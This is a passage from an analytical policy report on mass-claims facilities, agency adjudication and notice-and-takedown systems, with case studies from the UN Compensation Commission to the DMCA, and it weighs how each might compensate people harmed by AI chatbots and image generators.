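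People in category A received a fixed $2,500 each, or up to $5,000 for a family, and somewhat more if they promised not to claim under another heading. Because the sum was fixed, the Commission had little to decide except whether the person had been in Iraq or Kuwait and had left between the required dates. It checked this by computer where it could. The notes to *United Nations Compensation Commission* (1995), the first report on these claims, describe a database of arrivals and departures drawn from Iraqi, Kuwaiti and other records. Staff first put the claims and the travel records into the same format, so that passport AB-12345 would match AB/12345.

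For later claims the Commission sampled each country's files. The notes to *United Nations Compensation Commission* (1996), a collection of its decisions, work through a sample of 320. The evidence was conclusive for 97 per cent of claimants who had attached a passport or visa stamp, but for only 88 per cent of those who had attached an official identity card. The Commission would then pay everyone from that country with a stamp, and call for the paper files of those who had sent only an identity card. Roughly 3 per cent of the people with stamps would be paid on inconclusive evidence, but the Commission would not have to read the stamp holders' files outside the sample.

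The size of such a sample hardly depends on the number of claims. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, the usual formula is:

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

Here z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The required sample is largest when p is one half, and a margin of error of five percentage points then requires a sample of about 385 claims. A correction for small groups reduces this to 370 if there are 10,000 claims in total, but for a million claims it is still about 385.

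Category C was harder, because people had lost furniture, cars, wages and much else. Apart from the Egyptian bundle, there were about 430,000 claims, covering perhaps 1.3 million separate losses. The UN Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996) explains how the Commission valued them. For household goods, it used a regression model to estimate what a person with the same characteristics would typically have claimed, and paid the lower of that estimate and the amount claimed. For a car, it paid the lowest of the amount claimed, the original cost and the value in a standard table.

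Claimants received seven months' pay for lost wages. Those who had earned more than $750 a month received no more than they had asked for, so an engineer on $2,000 who claimed $9,000 got $9,000 rather than $14,000. This cap didn't apply to lower earners, because the lowest-paid workers had the most trouble with the forms. A cleaner on $300 got $2,100 even if she had asked for less. In a sample of more than 60,000 wage claims, the seven-month rule cut the total by about 47 per cent before the cap on higher earners was applied.

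The regression's weakness is that it was based on what people claimed, which may not be what they lost. If everyone had exaggerated by a third, the model's estimates would have included the exaggeration. A family with an unusually valuable library also could not recover its full value. The Commission checked samples of the evidence and found that at least nine in ten claimants had attached something besides the form, but attaching something is a low standard of proof.

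The commission also gave the two sides much less say than a court would. *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (Wooldridge and Elias, 2003), written by two people who worked there, describes a procedure in which panels of three experts investigated the claims and the parties took a limited part. Iraq could comment on general reports about the small claims but did not contest them individually, and nobody could appeal against an award. Iraq, which had been defeated and had accepted liability, had to put up with these limits, but an AI company that denied wrongdoing would not have to.

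According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Category C*, the Commission finished most category C claims by June 1999. It finished the last claims of any kind in 2005. Paying the awards took longer. Iraq was under sanctions and exported no oil through the UN's programme until December 1996. Ordinary claimants in categories A and C had received their full awards, without interest, by September 2000, ten years after the invasion. The Commission made its last payment, $629 million, in January 2022.

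Running the Commission cost $426 million, or about $159 per claim. That is 0.8 per cent of the awards. The very large awards to companies and governments lower that percentage, but the whole cost is still only 3.6 per cent of the $11.7 billion awarded to individuals. Shavell's estimates put the cost of lawsuits at 100 per cent or more of what victims receive. The comparison leaves out what claimants and their governments spent on preparing the claims, though governments could keep no more than 1.5 per cent of the smaller awards.

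In 2003 the UN Compensation Commission discovered that it had paid some people twice. It eventually traced $82.9 million in duplicates and overpayments to about 30,000 claims, corrected or recovered most of the money and wrote off $30.1 million. The Commission calls this a very low error rate, since the amount written off was 0.26 per cent of the awards to individuals. But 30,000 is about 2 per cent of the successful claims, and that count leaves out genuine claims that were rejected and inflated claims that were paid.

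### The September 11 funds

Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead, partly to protect the airlines from ruinous lawsuits. Anyone who took the money gave up the right to sue the airlines. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, paid out about $7 billion in under three years to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. About 97 per cent of eligible families took part. Administration cost $87 million, or 1.2 per cent of the amount paid out.

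The fund could easily verify deaths, because the authorities had lists of the dead, but injuries were harder to verify. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that a few days before the fund closed in June 2004, it had rejected 1,651 of 4,429 injury claims, while only about 90 death claims had failed or been withdrawn.

Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for people who fell ill after breathing the dust. According to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the fund had since received over 105,000 claims and awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 claimants. It was still receiving about 900 new claims a month in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* explains that people can file until October 2090 and that the total is not capped.

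Claimants now have to show that they were in lower Manhattan, or at one of the other sites, a quarter of a century ago. Papers have gone missing and memories have faded, so the fund collects lists from employers and unions. But claimants do not have to show that the dust caused their cancer. Castro (2026), in *9/11 death claims pass 10,000 as cancer toll keeps rising*, points out that official certification of a cancer does not mean anyone has proved what caused it in that person. The test is whether the person was there and has a listed condition. The programme therefore pays some people who would have fallen ill anyway, but it avoids an argument between medical experts in every claim.

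Disputes continue after claims move to a facility. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *VCF Program Statistics* (2026) lists 2,586 denials on the merits by the end of February 2026, and 555 returned for review. The fund held 655 appeal hearings in 2025. It no longer holds hearings on complications of prostate cancer, and instead uses medical records to decide whether those claimants get more than the standard $200,000. A new computer system meant to speed up the work is late. Florence and Gurney, in *The Computerization of Mass Tort Settlement Facilities*, warned that computers can save a facility a lot of money on each claim, but can also use up its money faster than anything else.

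### BP pays twice

BP hired Feinberg after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010. Under pressure from the White House, the company had promised $20 billion for damage from the spill. His Gulf Coast Claims Facility opened that August. In a year and a half, it received more than a million claims and paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses. Claimants who gave up the right to sue could take a fixed payment, $5,000 for a person or $25,000 for a business, with almost no further paperwork.

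BP paid Feinberg's firm $850,000 a month at first, and in 2011 a federal judge told Feinberg to stop calling himself fully independent of BP. An audit for the Justice Department later found that the facility had wrongly refused or underpaid about 7,300 claimants, who then received another $64 million.

In 2012 a court-supervised programme took over as part of a class settlement. It relied on formulas. If a business in the right area had lost revenue in 2010 and recovered in 2011 in a specified pattern, the programme assumed the spill was the cause. BP complained that money was going to firms the oil had never affected. The appeals court held in 2014 that BP had agreed to the formula, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. BP first estimated that the settlement would cost $7.8 billion but eventually paid well over $10 billion. There was also outright fraud. In 2016 a jury convicted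 two people who had given a law firm the names of thousands of supposed fishing crew who had never agreed to claim.

### When the fund is too small

BP's second settlement had no overall limit, so BP bore the cost of a generous formula. If the fund is fixed, that cost falls on the other victims. American asbestos companies that went bankrupt put money into trusts, which pay people as they fall ill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that by 2010 these trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, an average of about $5,300 each.

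The manufacturer Johns-Manville's trust opened in 1988 and ran short of cash within two years. It now assigns each disease a value and pays a percentage of that value, so that some money will be left for people who fall ill later. For several years it paid 5%, so someone with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that the trust valued at $350,000, received $17,500. The trust limits lawyers' fees to a quarter of the payment.

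Most victims had worked with several companies' asbestos, so they can claim from several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent. This gives their lawyers a reason to give each trust and company a slightly different account of the victim's exposure. In 2014 a bankruptcy judge let the gasket maker Garlock investigate 15 old cases and found that in every one the lawyers had held back evidence of exposure to other companies' products. He put Garlock's liability at $125 million, while the claimants had asked for more than $1 billion.

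When the Boy Scouts of America filed for bankruptcy in February 2020, it faced about 275 lawsuits over sexual abuse and knew of about 1,400 other possible claims. Law firms advertised for clients, and by November 82,209 people had filed claims. Much of the increase was unsurprising, because many victims stay silent for decades. But insurers suspected that some lawyers had signed hundreds of claims without checking them, and after forty years there was often no record to check a claim against.

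The settlement, of about $2.46 billion, averages roughly $30,000 a claim. Awards range from $3,500, for people who want a quick payment with little scrutiny, to $2.7 million for the worst abuse, and are lower for claims that would have been too late in court. Professional fees had passed $100 million by mid-2021, before any victim had been paid, and the settlement took effect only in April 2023. The trust first paid 1.5 per cent of each award, or $9,000 on a claim worth $600,000, because it did not yet know how much of each award it could afford to pay.

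### Redress ordered by a regulator

Britain has handled mass claims without creating a separate facility. For years its banks sold payment protection insurance alongside loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it. The regulator set rules on who was owed what, the banks applied them, and customers who disagreed could go to a free ombudsman. From January 2011 the banks paid out £38.3 billion, more than the trusts and both of BP's programmes put together. The deadline for complaints was 29 August 2019.

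A bank that judges complaints against itself has a reason to refuse them. In 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Lloyds £117 million for treating customers unfairly during a period when it rejected 37 per cent of 2.3 million complaints. The process was also so cumbersome that an industry of claims firms grew up around it. The National Audit Office estimated that by late 2015 these firms had taken between £3.8 billion and £5 billion for a service people could have had for free.

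The FCA's current scheme covers car loans on which the lender paid the dealer a commission that the borrower did not properly know about. Ingham (2026), in *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027 as legal challenges stall £9bn*, puts it at 12.1 million agreements, with an average payment of £829. Paying all of them would cost about £10 billion, so the £9 billion in the headline must be based on some borrowers not taking part.

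The calculation depends partly on the FCA's estimate that borrowers would have paid 17 per cent less interest without the hidden commission. On a four-year loan of £10,000 at 10 per cent a year, that would mean a rate of 8.3 per cent and a saving of about £360. In November, while preparing its response to lenders' legal challenges, the FCA found that it had misclassified some of the loans behind this adjustment (Business Quarter, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*, 2026). *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* (Jervis, 2026) reports that some borrowers could be underpaid as a result. An error of £10 on each of 12.1 million agreements would come to £121 million. Like an AI model, a formula repeats a mistake each time it is used, but it is also easy to correct for everyone.

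Payments were already unlikely before 2027 because carmakers are challenging the scheme in court. Wraight (2026) explains in *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final* that lenders may make early offers that match the scheme's terms, but a customer who accepts one gives up any further claim. Someone who settles before the FCA corrects its figures might therefore lose a little money.

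### Which AI harms would suit a facility?

The fastest of these facilities had a payer that was obliged to pay, and dealt with an event whose date and place everyone knew. Records kept by third parties showed who was affected, and the losses were similar enough to value from a table. *Bartz v. Anthropic* met all of these conditions. The Boy Scouts' trust had few records, and the current September 11 fund has more trouble getting them every year.

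For most AI harms, there is still no one to pay claims. Iraq paid after losing a war, and BP paid under pressure from the president, a federal law that made it liable for oil spills, and live footage of the leak. A company that disputes whether its chatbot is a product has no incentive to fund a facility until a court or regulator gives it a reason to. So a facility would usually come after a lawsuit and do little to replace it.

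If a company did have to pay, wrong answers would meet the other conditions quite well. For the million people who each lost $25 to a wrong refund deadline, the chat logs could identify the users, and the shop's records could show which of them then asked for a refund too late. Users who had deleted their chats or never signed in might be missing, so someone would have to order the company early on to preserve its logs. But at the Commission's average handling cost of $159 per claim, a facility would spend $159 million to hand out $25 million. Software should make this much cheaper today, but few people will fill in a form for $25, which is a reason to pay them without requiring a claim.

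A claims facility may suit hiring software best. The employer has every applicant's name, address and score, and knows when it used the program. Once somebody had proved that the program was biased, a facility could pay each rejected woman the same $2,000 as in the earlier example, without investigating her case. A court or regulator would still have to decide whether the program was biased, or the parties would have to settle.

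Deaths after conversations with a chatbot are too few so far to need mass processing. The Commission reviewed its injury and death claims largely one by one because there were fewer than 6,000. A grid could value the deaths, as Feinberg's did, and the logs are better evidence than most families have after a suicide. The obstacle is proving that the chatbot caused the death. A facility could borrow the September 11 fund's solution and pay whenever the log showed, for instance, that the chatbot had described a method or discouraged the user from seeking help in the month before the death. That would compensate some families whose relative would have died anyway and turn away others whose relative had a subtler but more damaging conversation. Taxpayers accept such a rule for the people who breathed the dust in Manhattan, but OpenAI would probably accept it only if it expected to do worse before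 juries.

The hardest people to find are those pictured in images that someone else generated. Because most requests to Grok were replies to someone else's post, X can often tell whose post the photograph came from, and a facility could write to that person. But the poster may not be the person pictured, since people also post photographs of actresses, former girlfriends and their own children. If the user uploaded the photograph to Grok's separate app, there may be no post to trace. Facial recognition might find some of these people, but it would mean searching the faces of millions of others. It would be less intrusive to let a woman submit her original photograph and search the logs for copies of it, although this helps only if she already suspects that someone used her picture and has the original.

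A grid could then set the payment by how explicit the image was, whether it was public and whether it showed a child. Consent would remain a separate question for each person. Sampling could help determine what the company owes. If a facility could trace and interview a random sample of about 385 of the people shown, it could estimate, to within five percentage points, the share who had not consented, and charge xAI accordingly. The people it failed to trace might well differ from the rest, which would bias the estimate. To pay the people shown, the facility would still have to find each of them.

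## How well do government agencies decide cases in bulk?

A claims facility usually deals with one disaster and then closes, but some government agencies decide similar claims year after year. In agency adjudication, officials rather than courts decide individual cases. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020), in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, point out that US federal agencies now decide more cases than all the regular federal courts combined. Officials in just two programmes, one for people too ill to work and one for veterans with injuries from their service, decide about 5 million claims a year.

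### From application to appeal

Social Security pays disability benefits to people whose health will keep them from working for at least a year. A state office makes the first decision from medical records, usually without meeting the applicant. A rejected applicant can ask for a second look, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but has some protection from its managers. Further appeals go to the agency's Appeals Council and then to the federal courts. The state offices approve somewhat more than a third of first applications. The judges approve about half of the cases they hear, partly because by then many applicants have a lawyer, newer evidence and worse health.

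In 2017 more than a million people were waiting for a hearing, and the average wait was about 600 days. That queue has since shrunk by more than half, but another formed at the first stage, where about 1.2 million people were waiting in mid-2024. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the backlog of initial claims has fallen by 23 per cent, and decisions come 40 days, or 17 per cent, sooner than in 2024. Those figures imply that the average wait fell from about 235 days to 195, which is still more than six months.

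The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is faster. It processed a record 3,111,399 disability claims in the year to September 2026 and approved more than 60 per cent, according to AM 1180 Radio's *VA Processes Record Number Of Veterans Disability Claims In 2026*. The average decision took 78.6 days at the end of May, down from 141.5 in January 2025 (American Legion, 2026). By July the backlog was below 70,000 for the first time since the pandemic began (Kime, 2026, *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years*).

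A veteran who disagrees with the decision can challenge it in three ways. Hennings, a former judge at the Board of Veterans' Appeals who now represents veterans, gives the results for fiscal year 2025 in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (2026). Audacy's *Board of Veterans Appeals surpasses 92,000 completed appeals ahead of 92nd birthday* (2025) reports the Board's own count of its decisions.

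| Route | What happens | Cases in fiscal 2025 | Granted at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplemental claim | The veteran adds new evidence | 685,669 | 48% |
| Higher-level review | A senior official rereads the same evidence | 283,975 | 24% |
| Board of Veterans' Appeals | A judge decides, with or without a hearing | Over 92,000 by late July | 37% |

The Board also sent 29 per cent of its cases back for more work without granting anything. In the first nine months of fiscal 2024, a case with a hearing took about 1,089 days, and the simplest kind of appeal took 866. A veteran who loses at the Board can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the VA.

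When the Board sends a case back, the VA counts it as a new supplemental claim and restarts the clock. The published averages therefore understate how long some veterans wait in total. Hennings traces much of the repeat work to a rule that generally keeps paid lawyers out of a case until after the first decision, so many veterans first learn what evidence they needed from their denial letter.

The VA puts its accuracy at 94 per cent. If that figure applies to whole claims, about 187,000 of last year's decisions contained a mistake. Katz (2026) reports in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* that the VA refused a claim from a veteran, Paul Rushing, citing a medical finding that his doctor had never made and illnesses he did not have. Katz also reports that pending higher-level reviews have doubled since January 2025, which could be due to more mistakes,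 slower reviewing or both. Hogan (2026) reports in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that VA employees blame an automated claims tool for some of the errors.

### One table for everyone

Social Security could not decide 2 million initial claims a year if it investigated every question from scratch. Its officials ask whether the applicant is working, whether she has a serious condition, whether that condition is on a list of conditions that automatically qualify, and whether she could still do her old job. If none of these questions settles the claim, they ask whether she could do any other job that exists in significant numbers.

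The agency used to answer that last question by calling a vocational expert to each hearing, and experts gave different answers about similar people. In 1978 it adopted the medical-vocational grid, a set of tables that replaced much of this testimony. An official decides how much physical strength the applicant has left, records her age, education and work experience, and looks up the result in the grid. For example, a woman with little schooling who has done only unskilled work and can still do light physical jobs counts as disabled at 55 but not at 54. Officials can make an exception for someone a few months short of an age cutoff.

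Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, lost her claim under the grid. An appeals court ruled that the agency had to name specific jobs she could do. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). It reasoned that the jobs that exist in the national economy are the same for every claimant, so the agency could settle that question once, by a general rule, instead of in every hearing. Campbell could still dispute the findings about her strength and argue that the grid did not fit her.

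The constitutional right to due process requires notice and a hearing before the government deprives people of protected rights (Zoldan, 2023, *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing*). Campbell still had a hearing under the grid, but there were fewer issues she could usefully argue.

An agency for AI injuries could divide its questions in the same way. It could decide once, for every user of a chatbot version, whether that version had a reasonable safeguard against describing suicide methods, but it would have to decide case by case whether a woman agreed to a sexualised picture. The grid works badly for injuries that are hard to put on a scale. It is based on physical strength, so Social Security often has to go back to the vocational expert when an applicant's main problem is depression. Psychosis after months of conversation with a chatbot would raise the same difficulty.

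General rules also go out of date. In 2024 Social Security's experts were still using a government dictionary of occupations last updated in 1991, and that June the agency told its staff to stop relying on 114 of the jobs in it. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a finding about one model might be useless for claims about the next.

### Accuracy, cost and dignity

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the Social Security programme, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that critics were judging the agency by three ideas of justice at once. He thought each was sensible, but that no agency could fully satisfy all three. A manager wants correct decisions at the lowest combined cost of mistakes and administration. A doctor or social worker wants to use professional judgement to help the person in front of them. A judge wants everyone to have a fair chance to tell their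 story and answer the evidence against them.

The manager's aim resembles Shavell's account of accident law, with mistakes in place of accidents. Suppose a decision on paper costs $200 and is right 85 per cent of the time, while a hearing costs $2,000 and is right 90 per cent of the time. Hearings cost $1,800 more per case and prevent one mistake in every 20 cases, so they are worthwhile only if a mistake does more than $36,000 of harm. By this test, a hearing is justified for a claim over a death but not for a claim for a $25 refund.

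But this calculation leaves out dignity. A mother may want an official to listen to her account of her son's death even if nothing she says will change the result. Mashaw had made this objection to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let Social Security stop a man's benefits before giving him a hearing. The Court weighed his interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government, and Mashaw thought it had left out the value of respectful treatment. A hearing can make decisions less accurate, for instance if a judge believes a confident witness over a truthful but hesitant one.

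Even so, Mashaw looked mainly to better management to improve Social Security, because most applicants never reach a hearing. Training, clear instructions and regular checks could improve decisions for every applicant. In a forthcoming article, *The New Due Process*, Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027) apply this idea to civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They argue that due process should cover how courts organise their work to decide large numbers of cases accurately, as well as the procedures available to people able to use them.

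### The luck of the draw

A well-managed agency should at least give similar people similar answers. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that a typical applicant's chance of winning at a Social Security hearing could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. Extreme grant rates can also be a sign of corruption. David Daugherty, a judge in West Virginia, decided 1,284 cases in fiscal 2010 and approved all but four. He later pleaded guilty to taking money from a lawyer whose clients he had approved.

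The VA has long known that it has a similar problem. In GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the VA acknowledged that equally competent officials could often reach different decisions on the same evidence. Hennings cites a 2005 GAO report that found average compensation ranged from $6,710 per veteran in Ohio to $10,851 in New Mexico. Some of that gap must come from differences between the veterans, but he thinks it was too large for those differences to explain fully.

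GAO recommended in 2023 that the Board study how consistent its judges are. According to GAO's follow-up to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board refused, saying that judges must be independent and that cases differ. This is a good reason not to order judges to agree, but it doesn't justify failing to measure how much they disagree. The Board could give the same 50 files to ten judges and compare their answers without changing anyone's decision.

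### Does checking decisions improve them?

The best evidence on whether an agency can correct itself comes from the Board. From 1998, a team of its staff lawyers read a random selection of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, realised that the random selection had created an experiment. One of them, David Ames, had run the review team and come to suspect that it was not helping veterans.

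Ho and colleagues used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, in which a review team had checked between 5 and 10 per cent of draft decisions. The drafts were selected at random, so if the extra review worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the court should have sent fewer of them back. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable difference in either rate between reviewed and unreviewed cases.

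Meanwhile, the Board was reporting to Congress that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute where Ho works, attributes these figures to reviewers counting errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Every extra error that the reviewers reported would have lowered the Board's published accuracy, so the review programme was supposed both to find mistakes and to show that there were few. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design.

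Veterans appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so three-quarters is not the error rate for all decisions. But the court's figures cast doubt on the Board's reported error rate. Veterans appeal 8 to 9 per cent of Board decisions, according to Hennings, and the court returns about 80 per cent of these, or about 7 per cent of all Board decisions. In fiscal 2024 the Board's reviewers found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, or about 4 per 100. The court therefore finds fault with a larger share of the Board's decisions than the Board's reviewers do, although it sees fewer than a tenth of them.

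The court and the reviewers define error somewhat differently. The court often returns a case because the Board explained its decision badly, and Hennings cites research showing that the Board frequently reaches the same result with better reasons. The study is therefore strong evidence that review failed to make decisions legally sound, but weaker evidence about how many veterans wrongly went without money. It also does not show that checking can never work, since a team that reported more than the most obvious errors might have had more effect.

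Ames and colleagues proposed reforms in their 2020 article, drawing on a pilot that Ames had designed at the Board. They argue that neither courts nor managers can fix the problem alone, and call for outside intervention, oversight by people with a stake in the system, and better internal management.

In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) told Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that one official at the Board of Veterans' Appeals calculated its accuracy rate with nobody checking, and that the Board had lost the data behind two of the four years GAO examined. Judges could ignore reviewers' advice, and nobody recorded whether they did. Since 2024, more than one official has worked on the calculation, and judges have had to state in writing whether they accept a correction. In December 2025, members of Congress proposed the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency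 Act of 2025*, which would require the Board to report what causes late decisions and returned cases.

The pressure for speed has since grown. The Board's output rose 62 per cent in a single year, from 52,661 cases in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. The Board reported 94 per cent accuracy in 2018. Its output reached 103,245 cases in fiscal 2023.

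### A tribunal that works online

Social Security and the VA decide what the government owes someone, so no opponent argues against the claimant. An AI injury claim would usually be against a company. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a closer model because it decides disputes between private parties. It operates almost entirely online.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 for disputes between owners of flats and took on small claims of up to C$5,000 the next year. A free online questionnaire first explains people's rights and suggests ways to settle. Anyone who still wants to claim pays a modest fee and negotiates with the other side online, helped by a case manager if necessary. If they cannot agree, a tribunal member usually decides from written arguments and documents, and a court can enforce the order. The tribunal also handles some claims of up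 to C$50,000 over car accidents.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has already decided an AI case of the kind that almost never reaches a court. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a funeral. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had been careless and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

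Moffatt did not need a lawyer and got a much better result than American courts offer someone with a small loss. But the ruling covered only Moffatt and came about 15 months after the mistake. Any other passenger given the same answer would have had to notice the mistake and file a separate claim. The tribunal receives several thousand applications a year. Even if it decided 10,000 a year, a million claims would take a century.

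Since January 2024 it has also heard claims over intimate images shared without consent, including altered ones. It can order people and websites to remove an image, and at first it could award up to C$5,000 in damages. In September 2025 it imposed a C$100,000 penalty on X, which had blocked one such image only for viewers in Canada.

### What would an agency for AI injuries need?

Such an agency would first need access to the companies' logs. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an official who said Social Security can now obtain complete medical records from some hospitals "within seconds or minutes". An AI agency could ask for a similar connection, so that a user who reported a harmful conversation would not have to find and submit it. The law would have to stop companies from deleting logs too early and protect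 users who don't want officials to read what they told a chatbot.

Logs record what a model wrote, but not whether a better safeguard would have prevented that output. The agency's engineers would have to test this on the same version of the model, and companies withdraw old versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The agency would also need clinicians for claims about self-harm and statisticians for claims about hiring. Unlike juries, which are newly chosen for each case, a small permanent staff could learn from thousands of cases.

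An agency that decides cases in bulk should be able to settle a shared question once. Congressional Research Service (2024) testimony describes official guidelines on how agencies can combine similar claims, but veterans have found it difficult to get theirs combined. In 1966 the US Air Force sent troops to clean up plutonium that an American bomber had scattered over Palomares, Spain. Many of them later challenged the way the Department of Veterans Affairs had estimated their exposure to radiation. In 2022 an appeals court ruled that a class action could not include veterans whose individual cases the Board of Veterans' Appeals had yet to decide. A law creating an AI agency could avoid this problem by letting the agency investigate a model as soon as the first few claims arrived.

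A schedule of losses could then set most payments, as the grids used by claims facilities do. For suicides, the agency would still have to decide causation, either at a hearing or by a presumption that is sometimes wrong. A company facing a large award would fight either one.

Both sides would need a right of appeal, but the Board's experience suggests appeals are a poor way to keep an agency accurate. They are slow, and people with small losses won't use them. An outside body could also take a random sample of files, decide them again without seeing the first decision, and publish how often the two decisions differed. A few hundred files a year would be enough for a useful estimate. The agency's managers should have no part in choosing what counts as an error.

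### What the US Constitution allows

An American agency could have all of this and still be unable to make an AI company pay. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal lawsuits of the kind that English common-law courts once heard, if more than $20 is at stake. The Supreme Court applied it to an agency's penalty in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had accused a fund manager, George Jarkesy, of misleading investors, tried him before one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had a right to a jury because the charge closely resembled a common-law claim for fraud and the penalty was meant to punish and deter.

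Negligence and fraud are common-law claims, so a federal agency probably could not order OpenAI to pay damages for a careless design, or fine it for deceiving parents about safety, unless the company agreed to the procedure or had access to a jury. Even the chatbot user's $25 loss exceeds the $20 minimum for the right to a jury.

*Jarkesy* does not threaten the programmes for disabled people and veterans. The Court left an exception for "public rights", which include benefits that the government grants, and it gave payments to veterans as an example. Congress could therefore let an agency use public money to compensate people injured by AI, without a jury. But the company responsible would have no new reason to take care unless Congress also found a way to make it pay.

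The ruling also leaves an agency free to investigate, publish its findings and sue a company in federal court, where a jury can decide. Orders to stop doing something are less open to legal challenge than penalties, because common-law courts did not traditionally issue them and the jury right does not normally apply. If the First Amendment allowed it, a federal tribunal could perhaps order X to take down a picture, as British Columbia's tribunal does.

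The law on penalties for breaking technical safety rules is less certain. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers under workplace safety rules without a jury. The majority in *Jarkesy* distinguished *Atlas Roofing* because those safety rules were unlike anything in the common law. A fine for failing to keep logs might fit *Atlas Roofing*, but a fine for carelessly injuring users looks much more like the claims that belong before a jury.

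The Seventh Amendment does not apply to state courts and agencies. A state could create a tribunal like British Columbia's that could award damages against AI companies, but most state constitutions also guarantee jury trials. A state could reduce that problem by letting either side ask for a jury trial after the tribunal's decision. Few people would ask for one over $25, but a company facing a million such claims might demand a jury in every case.

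## Does notice and takedown work at scale?

An agency can take months to reach a decision, and by then a harmful picture may have reached everyone it ever will. Notice and takedown is faster because no official or judge has to act first. Someone complains to the platform hosting the material, and the platform must remove it if the complaint is valid. American copyright owners have used such a system since 1998, so its record shows what happens when platforms receive millions of complaints.

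### The copyright procedure

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives online platforms a "safe harbour". A platform owes no damages for what its users copy if it removes material promptly after a proper notice, bans repeat offenders and meets a few other conditions.

Suppose a photographer finds her picture on a stranger's page. She sends the platform a notice that identifies the picture, gives its web address and her contact details, and states that she believes in good faith that the use is unlawful. She doesn't need a lawyer or a court order. The only thing she must state under penalty of perjury is that she is entitled to act for the copyright owner.

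The platform removes the picture and tells the person who posted it, who can reply with a counter-notice. In it, he must state under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake, give his name and address, and agree that a federal court can hear a case against him. The platform forwards this to the photographer. If she doesn't sue, the platform puts the picture back 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, so even a user with every right to post the picture has it offline for at least two weeks.

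A platform that is unsure about a notice nearly always gains by removing the material. Let v be the chance that the notice is valid, D the damages the platform would owe if it wrongly kept the material, and m what the material earns it. Removal is the cheaper choice whenever:

v × D > m

The normal minimum award for a registered work is $750. If a picture earns the platform $1, keeping it up loses money on average when the chance that the notice is valid is above 1 in 750. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the pressure to remove the picture, because a platform that loses the safe harbour is not automatically liable, and users who lose their posts may leave. But an employee's time also costs money, so reading a doubtful notice carefully is rarely worth it to the platform.

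### How many notices are wrong?

The best-known audit is by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They drew a random sample from 108 million removal requests sent over six months in 2013, mostly to Google's search engine, and had law students check each sampled request by hand. The sample contained 1,827 requests (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017, *Takedown in two worlds*). In 4.2 per cent of them, the material was plainly not the work the sender claimed to own. That implies about 4.5 million such mistakes among the 108 million requests, with a sampling-error range of 3.5 to 5.6 million.

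Urban and her co-authors had doubts about nearly 30 per cent of the requests, including those mistakes. Some did not properly identify the work, and about one in 14 targeted a possible fair use. A doubtful request can still be valid, so 30 per cent is not an error rate. Google complied with about 97.5 per cent of requests at the time.

The article *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that a sample made up mainly of notices to Google cannot represent all takedowns. The objection is correct. Most of the platforms that Urban and her co-authors interviewed received few notices and still had people read them. Google gave money for the research, but Urban and her colleagues write that no funder reviewed the methods or results.

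The automated systems of large companies had sent the requests in that sample. Urban and her co-authors also examined 1,732 requests about Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses. About 70 per cent of these raised serious questions. One person had sent 53 per cent of the 1,732 requests, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without that sender, the share raising serious questions falls to about 36 per cent, still higher than for the automated requests. Neither sample showed any use of the counter-notice.

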